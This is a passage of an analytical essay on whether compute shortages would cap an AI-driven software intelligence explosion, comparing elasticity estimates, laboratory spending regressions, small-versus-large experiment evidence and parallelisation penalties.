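Small changes in labour would reveal little about which row is right. Even with ten times the researchers, a laboratory would have to distinguish a 2.4-fold gain from a 3.0-fold gain to know whether its ceiling was 5.7-fold or 1,024-fold. Davidson concludes that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 make little difference until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. This may understate the difference, since a thousandfold increase in labour already gives three times as much speed at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2.

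Equal weights are a simplification, which can be checked against spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company minimises its costs, each input's share of research spending equals its elasticity. They also cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. By our arithmetic, giving labour a weight of one-third lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 from 5.7 to 2.8. Ten times the labour then gives a 1.75-fold gain, and a tenth of the labour gives a 2.8-fold loss. If labour has a weight of two-thirds instead, the ceiling is 15.6, the gain is 3.6-fold and the loss is 5.7-fold. The weights change the ceiling a great deal but hardly affect the asymmetry. In both cases, the loss from a tenfold cut in labour is about 1.6 times the gain from a tenfold increase, compared with 1.7 times at equal weights.

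A third may be too low a weight for labour. We can infer elasticities from spending shares only if a company can buy more of each input at the going price, and Greenblatt and Lifland point out that AI companies effectively can't pay more to get faster or much better employees. A laboratory could therefore have the right balance between chips and the researchers it can hire, and still be badly short of faster or much better ones.

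### Where the values of rho come from

Davidson was answering Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which argues that a shortage of computing power would probably stop a software intelligence explosion. Epoch AI thinks research needs both insight and experimental data. It knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two complement each other in AI, so it borrowed one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and physical capital is about 0.7. At that value, it argues, an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

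Davidson was unsure how Epoch AI arrived at that limit. It may have reasoned from the falling elasticity. Epoch AI had earlier judged an explosion about as likely as not if labour was the only input, so even a small decline in returns to labour could make one unlikely. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, the elasticity falls from 0.5 to 0.28 when labour grows tenfold. If better software multiplies the AI workforce in proportion, a feedback loop that was only just strong enough at the start would become too weak well before that point.

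*Micro Data and Macro Technology*, a working paper by Oberfield and Raval (2014), is the source of the 0.7 figure and found the elasticity stable since 1970. An elasticity of exactly 0.7 gives ρ = −0.43, which Davidson rounds to −0.4, and a ceiling of 5.0. The version published in 2021 gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7, with a slight decline over the period. At 0.5, the ceiling is 2.

Oberfield and Raval measured how much more capital, relative to labour, US factories use where wages are higher. They used the manufacturing census, which covers more than 180,000 factories in each round. The comparison works because wages differ between parts of the country, while machinery costs roughly the same everywhere. Individual factories do not readily replace labour with capital, with elasticities of about 0.3 to 0.5. The elasticity for the whole sector is higher because factories that rely heavily on machines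 gain customers from the others when wages rise.

Estimates for other parts of the economy vary more. Davidson had heard of values of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings from just under 2 to about 100.

AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest algorithmic progress of the software fields that Epoch AI examined in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, with each growing three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI suggests that better hardware may let researchers explore more complex ideas, some of which then make software more efficient. If so, a forecast that counts labour as the only input will overstate how far progress can accelerate. But as Epoch AI recognises, the two growth rates can't show how strongly labour and computing power complement each other. Even its best data, on the chess program Stockfish, can't separate their effects,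 because they measure research effort by the number of tests that developers ran, which depends on both.

Epoch AI also argues that programmers have long automated parts of their own work, first with code libraries and then with language models, without dramatically accelerating science. This suggests that research tasks complement one another, so that speeding up one shifts the delay to the next. An AI system that could do every task would remove this delay, but computing power would still be in short supply. Epoch AI accepts that the evidence on automation doesn't directly measure how far thinking can replace experiments.

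Economists who model AI research have not filled the gap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements but leaves out experiment compute, though it acknowledges that such compute could be a strong complement to labour. Only Whitfill and Wu have tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour directly from data on AI companies, and Cunningham and colleagues describe their attempt as inconclusive.

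### From factories to laboratories

A factory estimate might not apply to AI research. According to Davidson, in typical studies the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, whereas automation could change it by several orders of magnitude. The formula assumes that σ stays constant over that range. Economists chose this assumption for its mathematical convenience, and as far as Davidson knows, nobody has tested it over such a large range. Even if the formula fits within a factor of two, the real curve could flatten sooner than the formula implies or never flatten, so the estimated ceiling could be too high or too low.

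Another difficulty, Davidson argues, is that most estimates capture what happens within a year or so of a change, and inputs replace each other more readily over longer periods. This is less of a problem for the study by Oberfield and Raval that Epoch AI cites. Regional wage differences in the United States last for decades, so Oberfield and Raval measured how factories respond to a permanent difference in costs.

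However, their baseline leaves out the invention of new technology, which is where long-run substitution could matter most. In *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, Jones (2003) fully develops his suggestion that extra labour helps more once people invent methods that can use it. He treats each production technique as an idea suited to one mix of inputs, so σ is below 1 in the short run. How far it rises later depends on how easily people can find techniques for the new mix.

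Jones shows that if the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution, σ rises to exactly 1 in the long run and the ceiling disappears. Under this distribution, the odds that an idea better than the current best is at least 10 per cent better do not depend on how good the current best is. Oberfield and Raval likewise find that allowing technology to change puts σ between their baseline estimate and 1.

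In AI research, the new techniques would be ways of learning more from less computing power. Davidson expects fast AI workers to find them quickly. But finding them is also research, and if it requires experiments, the shortage of computing power would slow it too. Nobody knows whether ideas for running research follow Jones's distribution, either. His paper is a preliminary draft about whole economies, and in it he gives a reason why the ceiling might rise over time but doesn't estimate how fast.

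Davidson gives an example in which labour completely replaces computing power. With infinitely many AI workers, a laboratory could simulate an experiment by having them do all the arithmetic in their heads. This is impractical, but it shows that fixed computing power does not set an absolute ceiling on the gain from more labour. A practical ceiling could still hold for any workforce a company might actually have.

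The manufacturing studies also observe only the number of workers, and include nobody who thinks 50 times faster than a person or has better ideas than any living researcher. Davidson expects such improvements to run into a shortage of computing power less quickly than extra staff would. In the formula, this would mean that better researchers raise K as well as L. If choosing better experiments made each chip ten times as informative, the ceiling would be ten times as high, whereas extra copies of an average researcher might not raise it at all.

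Davidson also argues that the ceilings look too low. After talking to AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. With equal weights, these correspond to ρ below −0.3 and −0.2 respectively. He infers ρ from his estimate of the ceiling, rather than the usual reverse, so the result is only as reliable as his judgement about what researchers could do with fixed chips.

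He gives most weight to the possibility that some routes to better AI, such as improving the code around a finished model, need no compute-intensive experiments. In the CES formula with a negative ρ, progress stalls when either labour or computing power runs short. But a laboratory with plentiful labour could choose the route that makes best use of it, so a shortage of computing power would cap progress only if it blocked every route.

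Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Allowing for the shortage of computing power, he gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) could rise 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Epoch AI considers an explosion unlikely by default, but says its evidence is too weak to rule out a σ of 1 or more. Davidson wondered whether he and Epoch AI really disagreed.

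### Bob, the abacus and ten years of cheaper chips

Greenblatt used the story of Bob, the lone researcher with all our chips, to criticise the assumption of equal weights, which wrongly gives Bob's world the same low ceiling as ours. Different weights would correct this. Suppose a present-day laboratory has 4,000 researchers who each think ten times as fast as Bob, giving it 40,000 times his labour. If ρ is −0.4 and the laboratory is balanced, the formula gives an elasticity to labour of 0.99 in Bob's world and a ceiling of about 40,000 times his pace.

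The Bob example is therefore an objection to assuming that the two inputs are balanced. Davidson reasonably replies that we would recognise a badly unbalanced world. The formula also treats its two inputs alike, so a negative ρ caps what extra chips can achieve with a fixed staff. In the abacus example, people with today's researchers but no modern chips could use equal weights and wrongly conclude that such chips would make research just a few times faster. Greenblatt took this as a reason to prefer a ρ closer to 0 or a different formula.

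His strongest evidence comes from the period since 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest and started the current era of AI. Greenblatt and Lifland estimate that computing power for research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since then. Elsewhere Greenblatt estimates about eight, compared with three or four for the number of people working at the frontier. If computing power and labour are strong complements, they could have been in balance for only a small part of that time.

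Our own arithmetic shows that the problem is severe. We assume that computing power has grown by eight orders of magnitude since 2012 and labour by four, so each unit of computing power had 10,000 times as much labour then as it has now. If ρ is −0.4 and the inputs are balanced today, the elasticity to labour in 2012 was only about 0.02, and doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by less than 2 per cent. If the inputs were balanced in 2012 instead, the elasticity today is about 0.98, and enough labour could make research more than 10,000 times as fast. With a balance halfway between the two, more labour could still make research today up to about 140 times as fast.

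Anyone who believes the ceiling is near 5.7 must therefore also believe that extra researchers were almost useless when AlexNet appeared. Greenblatt doubts this. He thinks more labour would obviously have helped even three or four years before he wrote, when laboratories had a hundredth of the computing power. If he is right, the formula implies that the chips added since then have left much more room for extra labour to help.

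One reply in the discussion was that chips became far cheaper while wages rose, so companies would have bought more chips per researcher unless the two were perfect complements. This is correct, and a better test is how the share of the budget spent on chips has changed. When σ is below 1, a fall in the price of chips raises purchases by a smaller proportion, so that share should shrink. Greenblatt thinks it clearly false that AI companies have spent a smaller and smaller share on computing power. If he is right, either σ is not below 1 or something else has increased the need for chips.

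For effective labour to have kept up with the growth in computing power, which was eight orders of magnitude, each researcher would now have to do the work of at least 10,000 people from 2012. A defender of the formula would have to argue that better tools have made researchers that much more productive.

Davidson accepted most of this. He called the historical argument a compelling objection to the simple formula and said it made him more confident that the formula's ρ is above −0.2. He thought the argument was weaker if the scarce input is experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because the number of those a laboratory can run has changed much less.

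### When only computing power can run short

Greenblatt also considered how a low ceiling could be consistent with the past. The CES formula treats labour and computing power alike, but a different model could let computing power limit progress while labour, over a wide range, does not. The pace might be K^a × M(L), where a is a positive constant and M is a multiplier that rises with labour up to some maximum.

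In such a model, more chips always help, because even a small staff can use them to run larger experiments. More labour helps only up to the maximum, which hardly depends on how many chips the laboratory has. This could happen if researchers always learned more from one large experiment than from many small ones, and if nobody could improve the design of the large ones beyond a certain point. Research in 2012 would then have gained as much from extra staff as the CES formula with a high σ suggests, and adding chips would never have stopped helping.

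Greenblatt found the model somewhat plausible but disliked one of its implications. If a laboratory kept increasing its chips and researchers at the same rate, additional researchers would eventually contribute nothing, however many chips it had. Davidson found this less strange because a laboratory with more chips also trains larger models, and an experiment using a billionth of the largest run's computing power might reveal nothing about that run. He thought neither this problem nor a limit on experimental design was likely to matter before research had become ten times as fast.

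The model also produces a low ceiling only if the maximum is just above today's labour. The frontier workforce has grown at least a thousandfold since 2012 without reaching the maximum, so it would be a coincidence if only a few times more labour were enough to reach it. Greenblatt questions this kind of coincidence with his example of slow aliens. Unlike the CES formula, this model gives no reason for companies to be near the bend, because researchers well short of the maximum can still make full use of their chips.

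Davidson also sketched a possibility in which progress depends on how many experiments can be run in sequence. He set weekly progress equal to the logarithm of the sum of 1,000 and research effort, where effort is the square root of the product of labour and experiments. Progress then rises almost linearly with effort while effort is far below 1,000, and very slowly once it is far above.

The result depends on where a laboratory starts. We counted only progress beyond what the formula gives for no effort. By our arithmetic, a laboratory with an effort of 10 would gain a factor of 9.6 from a hundred times the labour and lose a factor of 10 from a hundredth of it. A laboratory with an effort of 1,000 would gain a factor of 3.5 or lose a factor of 7.3. Davidson objected that a sceptic would have to pick the constant carefully to get a large gain between the slow aliens and today's laboratories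 but only a small one beyond. He added that, in other sciences, such a formula would mean that expanding research past a certain size was pointless, which has never happened in practice. He still expected the need to run experiments in sequence to limit AI research to some extent, and cheaper or more plentiful chips would not remove that limit.

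## Whether the scarce input is computing power or large experiments

Davidson replies to the historical argument by saying that laboratories may run short of large experiments rather than chips, because experiments have to grow along with the models to be informative.

### Counting experiments instead of chips

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu turn this idea into a formula. They define the number of near-frontier experiments that a laboratory can run as

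E = x · K_res / K_tra

Here K_res is the computing power a laboratory spends on research, K_tra is the computing power it spends on training its models, and x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. Suppose K_res and K_tra are equal. If only full-sized experiments are informative, x is 1 and the laboratory can run one experiment. If researchers can extrapolate accurately from runs a thousandth of the size, x and E are both 1,000. E replaces raw computing power in the CES function.

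Buying more chips doesn't raise E if full-sized training runs grow as fast as the research budget, and E falls if they grow faster. Better algorithms don't raise it either, because they make experiments and full-sized runs more efficient by the same factor. A laboratory can get more near-frontier experiments only by giving research a larger share of its chips, training smaller models, or learning to extrapolate further.

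If the formula uses raw computing power, it implies that extra researchers were almost useless in 2012, which Greenblatt found hard to believe. But if it uses E instead, and E has stayed flat while the frontier workforce has grown a thousandfold, there were a thousand times as many useful experiments per researcher in 2012 as there are now, and people were the scarce input. If ρ is −0.4 and the two inputs matter equally today, we calculate that doubling the researchers in 2012 would have made progress 1.9 times as fast, while doubling the experiments would have added only 4 per cent. A sceptic can therefore accept that extra researchers used to help a lot and still expect little from them now.

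Davidson illustrated the point by imagining that computing power had grown as it did, but nobody could run an experiment larger than AlexNet. There would soon have been too few people to plan all the small experiments, and extra chips would have stopped helping. Greenblatt replied that automated searches could have used the chips. Davidson agreed that this makes a difference, but he wasn't sure what the equivalent would be for a laboratory with plentiful labour and few chips. If there isn't one, it is easier to replace missing researchers with chips than the reverse. That would reduce the loss from a cut in labour without raising the gain from an increase.

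The revised argument still depends on a coincidence. The ratio of experiments to researchers has changed by three orders of magnitude, so the balance could have fallen at a workforce a hundred times larger than today's. Sensible spending may again explain why it would fall at today's workforce. The argument also requires E to have stayed roughly flat, which nobody outside the laboratories has measured.

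### What four laboratories bought as prices changed

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution, from companies' spending. If a company minimises its costs, then

ln(K_res / H) = σ · ln(w / r) + a constant

where H is the number of staff, w is their wage and r is the price of computing power. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope σ. In the experiments version, the price of one experiment is the price of computing power multiplied by the size of a training run. This adds a term for training compute to the right-hand side, with a coefficient of 1 − σ.

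The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with one observation per company per year and 27 in all. Each regression compares a company only with itself in other years, so lasting differences in productivity between companies do not affect the estimates. The table gives the main estimates and the checks, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
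|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages used to predict company wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make researchers and large experiments perfect complements. The estimate is also too imprecise to exclude the 0.7 that Epoch AI borrowed from manufacturing, since two standard errors above it is 0.73.

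Whitfill and Wu describe the checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, which is true of the right-hand column but overstates the similarity in the left. From 2020 onwards, the estimate with raw compute is within one standard error of 1, and with recalculated prices it is below 1, which would make compute and labour weak complements. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 325 times today's pace. That ceiling would hardly matter to a forecast, but the main estimate implies strong substitution.

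The two main estimates imply opposite asymmetries. If σ is 2.58 and the weights are equal, ten times the labour makes research 4.6 times as fast, while a tenth of the labour slows it by a factor of only 2.2. A thousand times the labour makes research 330 times as fast, while a thousandth slows it by a factor of 3. If σ is 0 and the laboratory starts in balance, extra labour adds nothing, while a tenth of the labour cuts research effort to a tenth.

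Neither estimate fits well with what people believe about laboratories. An estimate of 2.58 implies that a company with no researchers would still advance at about a third of today's pace, using its chips alone. This estimate is the most favourable to a large gain from automation, but it contradicts the first premise of the slow-company argument, that SlowCorp would be at least ten times slower than NormalCorp. Anyone who accepts that premise must reject the estimate, at least for large cuts in labour. An estimate of zero implies that more thought about which experiments to run and how to design them could not speed up progress at all.

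### Why the same data give opposite answers

Suppose that over some period computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, staff grow tenfold, and research compute and training runs both grow a thousandfold. Each researcher then has 100 times as much compute, in response to a tenfold fall in its relative price. Since 100 is 10 squared, σ is 2.

If we count experiments, their number hasn't changed, so each researcher has a tenth as many. Each experiment uses a thousand times as much computing power at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. This hundredfold rise in price has led to only a tenfold fall in experiments per researcher, so σ is 0.5.

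In both calculations, compute takes a growing share of the research budget. If compute has become cheaper, its growing share means that companies are replacing people with chips, so the inputs are substitutes. But if experiments have become more expensive, the share is growing because companies can't do without them, so the inputs are complements. The spending data don't show whether laboratories are buying computing power or large experiments.

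### How much the data can bear

The weakest figure is research compute, which companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu take the ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and apply it to all four companies in every year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

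The assumption also leaves the second regression with little information, and none about how many experiments companies ran. If research compute is always a third of training compute, training compute appears on both sides of the equation, and once the regression controls for it, only headcount is left to explain. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means that, for a given amount of training compute, a company employed about 0.1 per cent more people when wages were 1 per cent higher relative to chip prices.

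This weakens the main reason for preferring the experiments model. Whitfill and Wu argue that if the raw-compute model were correct, controlling for training compute shouldn't change the estimate of σ, yet it fell from 2.58 to −0.10. But training compute is a component of the dependent variable in this regression, so adding it as a control would usually change the estimate whichever model was true.

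Later estimates put the ratio of research to training compute far above a third. Epoch AI worked from reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and recorded $1 billion for research, spread over several years. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates the two categories. Epoch AI assumed that the research cost was spread over two years, which doubles it to $2 billion, and treated the total of $5 billion as research and development. It estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost roughly $500 million. Cunningham and colleagues count the remaining 90 per cent as experiments, though it also includes synthetic data and unreleased models.

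Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar split at two much smaller Chinese companies that published accounts before listing their shares. Final runs took 12.3 per cent of the research and development compute budget at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. By our arithmetic, OpenAI spent about 9.4 times as much on everything else as on final runs, nearly 30 times the ratio in the regressions. That would pay for about 940 experiments a year, each 1 per cent of the size of its final runs combined. The true number is lower because part of the money went on other things and because, as Denain and Wu note, experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs.

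An error that stayed the same every year would only change the constant in the regression, but a drift in the ratio would matter a great deal. The table repeats the invented example with different growth in research compute, while prices, staff and training runs change as before.

| Growth in research compute | Change in near-frontier experiments | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
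|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | Fall to a tenth | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000-fold | None | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10,000-fold | Rise tenfold | 3 | 0 |

In the first row, the two models agree, and returns to labour are symmetric in both. A tenfold drift over a decade would be easy to miss in data like these, because the assumed level may be wrong by a factor of 30.

The ratio does seem to change. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each generation of GPT, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. The company's total spending on computing power was rising quickly over the same period, and Epoch AI reports that it has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times the 2025 figure. OpenAI could therefore probably run more full-sized experiments in 2025 than the year before, and the number it can run is partly its own choice.

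The other inputs are rough as well. The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from operations and product staff. This is a problem unless the mix stayed constant, which is doubtful for companies that began selling products during the period. The wage data are good for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, when their financial statements gave total spending on staff. For other years and companies, Whitfill and Wu relied on job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They took chip prices from cloud rental rates and guessed which chips each company was using. For years without a major release, they reused the previous year's training compute.

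Hiring also affects wages, because a fast-growing laboratory bids up pay as it hires. Headcount and wages can therefore rise together even if high wages discourage hiring, and this biases σ downwards. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using local wages for skilled workers to predict what each company paid. Their estimate of σ for experiments rose only to 0.13, but local wages predicted company pay much less well in that regression than in the one with raw compute.

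Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the experiments model when they first presented the work, though they said the evidence shouldn't change anyone's mind by much. They were right to be cautious. The data make it fairly likely that compute's share of research spending has grown, which counts against treating raw compute and labour as strong complements, but they provide almost no independent evidence that large experiments are the scarce input.

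### Whether small experiments predict large runs

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, were still unsure whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute. Evidence on how ideas perform at different scales bears on this more directly than budgets do. If small experiments reliably predict the results of a large run, x is high and a laboratory has far more useful experiments than it needs.

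People who train large models report that predictions from small experiments often fail. Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that researchers work through long lists of ideas, testing each at several model sizes to see whether the improvement follows a predictable curve. Some changes do, but others help a small model and harm a large one, and nobody knows in advance which will do so. A team that experimented only on small models could end up choosing methods that don't scale, so it has to keep doing large runs too. In the debate over Greenblatt's article, one commenter guessed that laboratories typically prove a new method at a scale within a factor of 100 of the final training run.

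Some research may be impossible on small models. Davidson asked whether any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have led to reasoning models, tool use, or training on human feedback. Models that small might be too weak to show any benefit from these techniques.

A small-scale result has misled the field at least once. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that the rule gave too little to data, and the team's replacement became known as Chinchilla scaling. Later work traced the mistake partly to the small models in the original experiments. It also found errors in how the OpenAI researchers counted parameters and set the learning rate at the start of training. More careful researchers could have avoided both errors without larger runs.

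In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how the value of past discoveries depends on model size. They trained small language models with and without various improvements and recorded how much computing power each needed to reach the same accuracy. Most individual changes reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. As models grew larger, transformers with and without modern refinements improved at almost the same rate, so those refinements are worth about as much in a small model as in a large one.

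By contrast, the advantage of the transformer, the 2017 network design that underlies today's language models, grew with the accuracy required. The older design it replaced, the LSTM, needed 7.9 times as much computing power to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these measurements to the largest models of 2023 and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency over the LSTM. The switch to an early form of the transformer contributed a factor of 352 and Chinchilla scaling a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

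The study suggests that important discoveries can be made without large experiments. Its largest model had only 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, but the experiments still showed that transformers are better and that their lead grows with size. Even when a discovery's benefits come mostly at large scale, researchers can detect it at small scale by testing several model sizes and comparing how quickly performance improves.

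However, the sample favours small experiments, because every change in it had already worked in large models. It leaves out ideas that looked good in small tests and then failed, which are the ones Douglas was describing. The study shows that small experiments can identify changes that work in large models, but not how often they also give false positives. If false positives are common, a laboratory would still have to check its ideas in expensive runs.

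*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power used for the paper that introduced each one. About half needed no more than it took to train GPT-2. Nine needed almost none, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently, and checking that the result is unchanged doesn't require training a whole model.

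Among the rest, the computing power used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If discoveries required experiments of a fixed size relative to the frontier, it should have grown as fast as the computing power used in training runs, for which Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year among notable models. At those rates, the size of a typical innovation's experiments relative to training runs falls to about an eleventh of its former level every five years. That is evidence against the strict form of the experiments model. But if the frontier were irrelevant, the only obvious reason for experiments to have grown so much would be that researchers had more chips and used them.

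But Barnett counts only the computing power used for the original paper, and later tests at full scale may have used much more. His catalogue therefore suggests that researchers can have a good idea and show that it works in principle without near-frontier experiments. It doesn't show whether a laboratory needs such experiments before it will risk using the idea in its next big model.

### Working at a smaller scale

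Even if results don't transfer to larger scales, a laboratory can aim for a smaller training run. Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for about 10^25 operations, roughly a thousandth of what it might otherwise use. Each near-frontier experiment would then need a thousandth of the computing power, so the company could run a thousand times as many. He estimated that making up for the smaller training run would take a little over four years of algorithmic progress. Davidson called the strategy plausible.

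Whether working at a smaller scale is worthwhile depends on how much faster the research goes there. Suppose a shortage of large experiments holds AutomatedCorp to today's pace at the frontier, one year of progress per year. At the smaller scale it starts about four years behind, so it must progress more than about five times as fast to be ahead by the end of the year. That seems a modest requirement, given AutomatedCorp's workforce and a thousand times as many experiments.

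A smaller target also changes the conditions for an intelligence explosion. If training runs keep using all the available chips, better algorithms increase the AI workforce but not the number of near-frontier experiments, and strong complementarity between the two stops the acceleration. If the company instead holds the capability of its largest model fixed, each gain in efficiency reduces the computing power needed for both AI workers and experiments, so the two inputs grow together and neither runs short. Davidson raised this point with Whitfill and Wu, who accepted the reasoning. In the notation of the Jones equation, the condition for acceleration is then once again that λ is larger than β.

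The findings on scale give a reason for doubt. Cunningham and colleagues report that efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized training but only 1.5-fold for small models. They show how a lack of compute could block progress with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. Better algorithms then help only until quality catches up with training compute. After that, AutomatedCorp couldn't use even a huge improvement until it had more chips.

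They also offer another explanation for the pattern. Laboratories may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. Only academic groups with few chips had much reason to look for methods that use small runs well. A company with fixed computing power and a vast AI workforce would also have that reason, and might find that small-scale progress had been slow only because so few people were working on it. The historical figures fit both explanations equally well, so they can't show how much AutomatedCorp would lose by working at a smaller scale.

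This freedom to choose reduces the asymmetry that the experiments model predicts. A laboratory with far more labour would run smaller experiments, and more of them, to make use of its workers. One that lost most of its researchers would run fewer and larger experiments, which need less planning per chip. Both would do better than a formula with a fixed E predicts. The companies in Whitfill and Wu's data never faced such an imbalance, so their behaviour doesn't show how far they could adjust.

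Greenblatt had another objection to the strict version, in which researchers can learn only from experiments close to the frontier. If results don't carry over to runs that use ten or a hundred times more computing power, then nothing researchers have learned so far will help them build the more powerful systems they hope to train at that scale. Yet laboratories still use transformers, as well as mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of a network for each word. He also questioned why the size of today's largest run should matter to a company aiming for a certain level of capability, whatever size of run that takes.

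The commenter who had guessed at a factor of 100 accepted that old discoveries keep much of their value. He thought that gains accumulate, but that each further gain takes more resources than the last, as in the fishing-out effect. This view is easier to defend than the strict version, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Fishing out slows laboratories with many researchers as well as those with few, and by itself it doesn't explain why the loss from removing researchers should be larger than the gain from adding them.

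## Changing the number, speed and quality of researchers

The CES formula and the experiments model both treat research labour as a single quantity, so in both, halving the staff has the same effect as halving everyone's speed. In practice the two changes would be quite different. Halving the staff leaves fewer people to coordinate, while halving everyone's speed leaves the same number but makes experiments finish sooner relative to their thinking. The asymmetry between losses and gains may therefore depend on whether the number of researchers or their speed changes.

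### More or fewer people

Forecasters usually write the parallelisation penalty (the stepping-on-toes effect in the Jones equation) as an exponent p, so that N people working at the same time make progress in proportion to N^p. Since p is the elasticity of progress to headcount, if p is lower above today's headcount than below it, halving headcount slows progress by a larger factor than doubling headcount speeds it up.

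Greenblatt and Lifland assume that returns to research labour are asymmetric. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, and they apply an exponent of about 0.7 to that difference in headcount. AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff, and there they use 0.3. Since 5^0.7 is 3.1 and 50^0.3 is 3.2, headcount contributes about a factor of three to both the jump from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and the jump from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. They describe this as a fairly aggressive correction for the parallelisation penalty.

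The correction makes the two jumps comparable only because the upward one is ten times larger. It implies that equal factors up and down would have unequal effects, and we can calculate the difference from the two exponents.

| Factor | Loss from dividing staff by it | Gain from multiplying staff by it | Increase needed to match the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 43-fold |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 215-fold |
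| 50 | 15.5 | 3.2 | 9,200-fold |

People who argue for symmetry overall still accept a marked asymmetry in the number of researchers. With an exponent of 0.3, even a thousandfold increase in number alone would make research only about eight times as fast. They can still argue for overall symmetry because automation would supply workers in enormous quantities, and because changes in speed and quality don't face the same diminishing returns.

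Neither exponent comes from data. The exponent p could plausibly fall as a company grows, since 4,000 people form about 8 million pairs who might need to know what each other is doing, and 200,000 people form about 20 billion. But the drop from 0.7 to 0.3 at exactly NormalCorp's size is a simplifying assumption. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to the *AI 2027* scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guess that 30 times as many researchers would make progress three times as fast, with a 90 per cent range from 1.5 to 6. That implies an exponent of 0.32, with a range from 0.12 to 0.53. This is close to Greenblatt's 0.3 but supports it only weakly, because Lifland worked on both.

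A critic in the online debate over these forecasts thinks the penalty is even larger. He argues that an extra researcher working alongside the others adds very little to AI progress, and can slow it if his judgement is worse than theirs. He may be right, but if this already applies to the last few hundred people a laboratory hired, losing them would also do little to slow its progress. Returns to headcount would then be low both above and below today's level, so they would not be asymmetric.

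### How a limit on parallel work would slow the feedback loop

In the standard model, forecasters can judge whether automating AI research would start an intelligence explosion by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. If algorithms have improved faster, returns to research are high enough for progress to accelerate. Trammell argues that this comparison is not enough if a laboratory can use only a limited number of researchers at once, because forecasters then also need to know how fast that limit rises as technology improves.

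He distinguishes three cases. If the tools for dividing and recombining research improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. (If algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort, there is no explosion in any of these cases.)

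Suppose an automated laboratory starts with exactly as many AI workers as it can use. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the workforce but raises the number of workers the laboratory can use by only 50%. After ten doublings, it has 1,024 times as many workers but can use only about 58 times as many. Because the surplus workers make no difference, whether progress is still accelerating depends on whether the 58-fold increase more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

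Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to combine their work. If that is true of AI laboratories today, they are still below the plateau, and a moderate rise in staff should help about as much as an equal cut would hurt. The asymmetry would appear only with the much larger increases that automation makes possible. He doesn't estimate how large the increase would have to be, and says researchers have barely studied the question.

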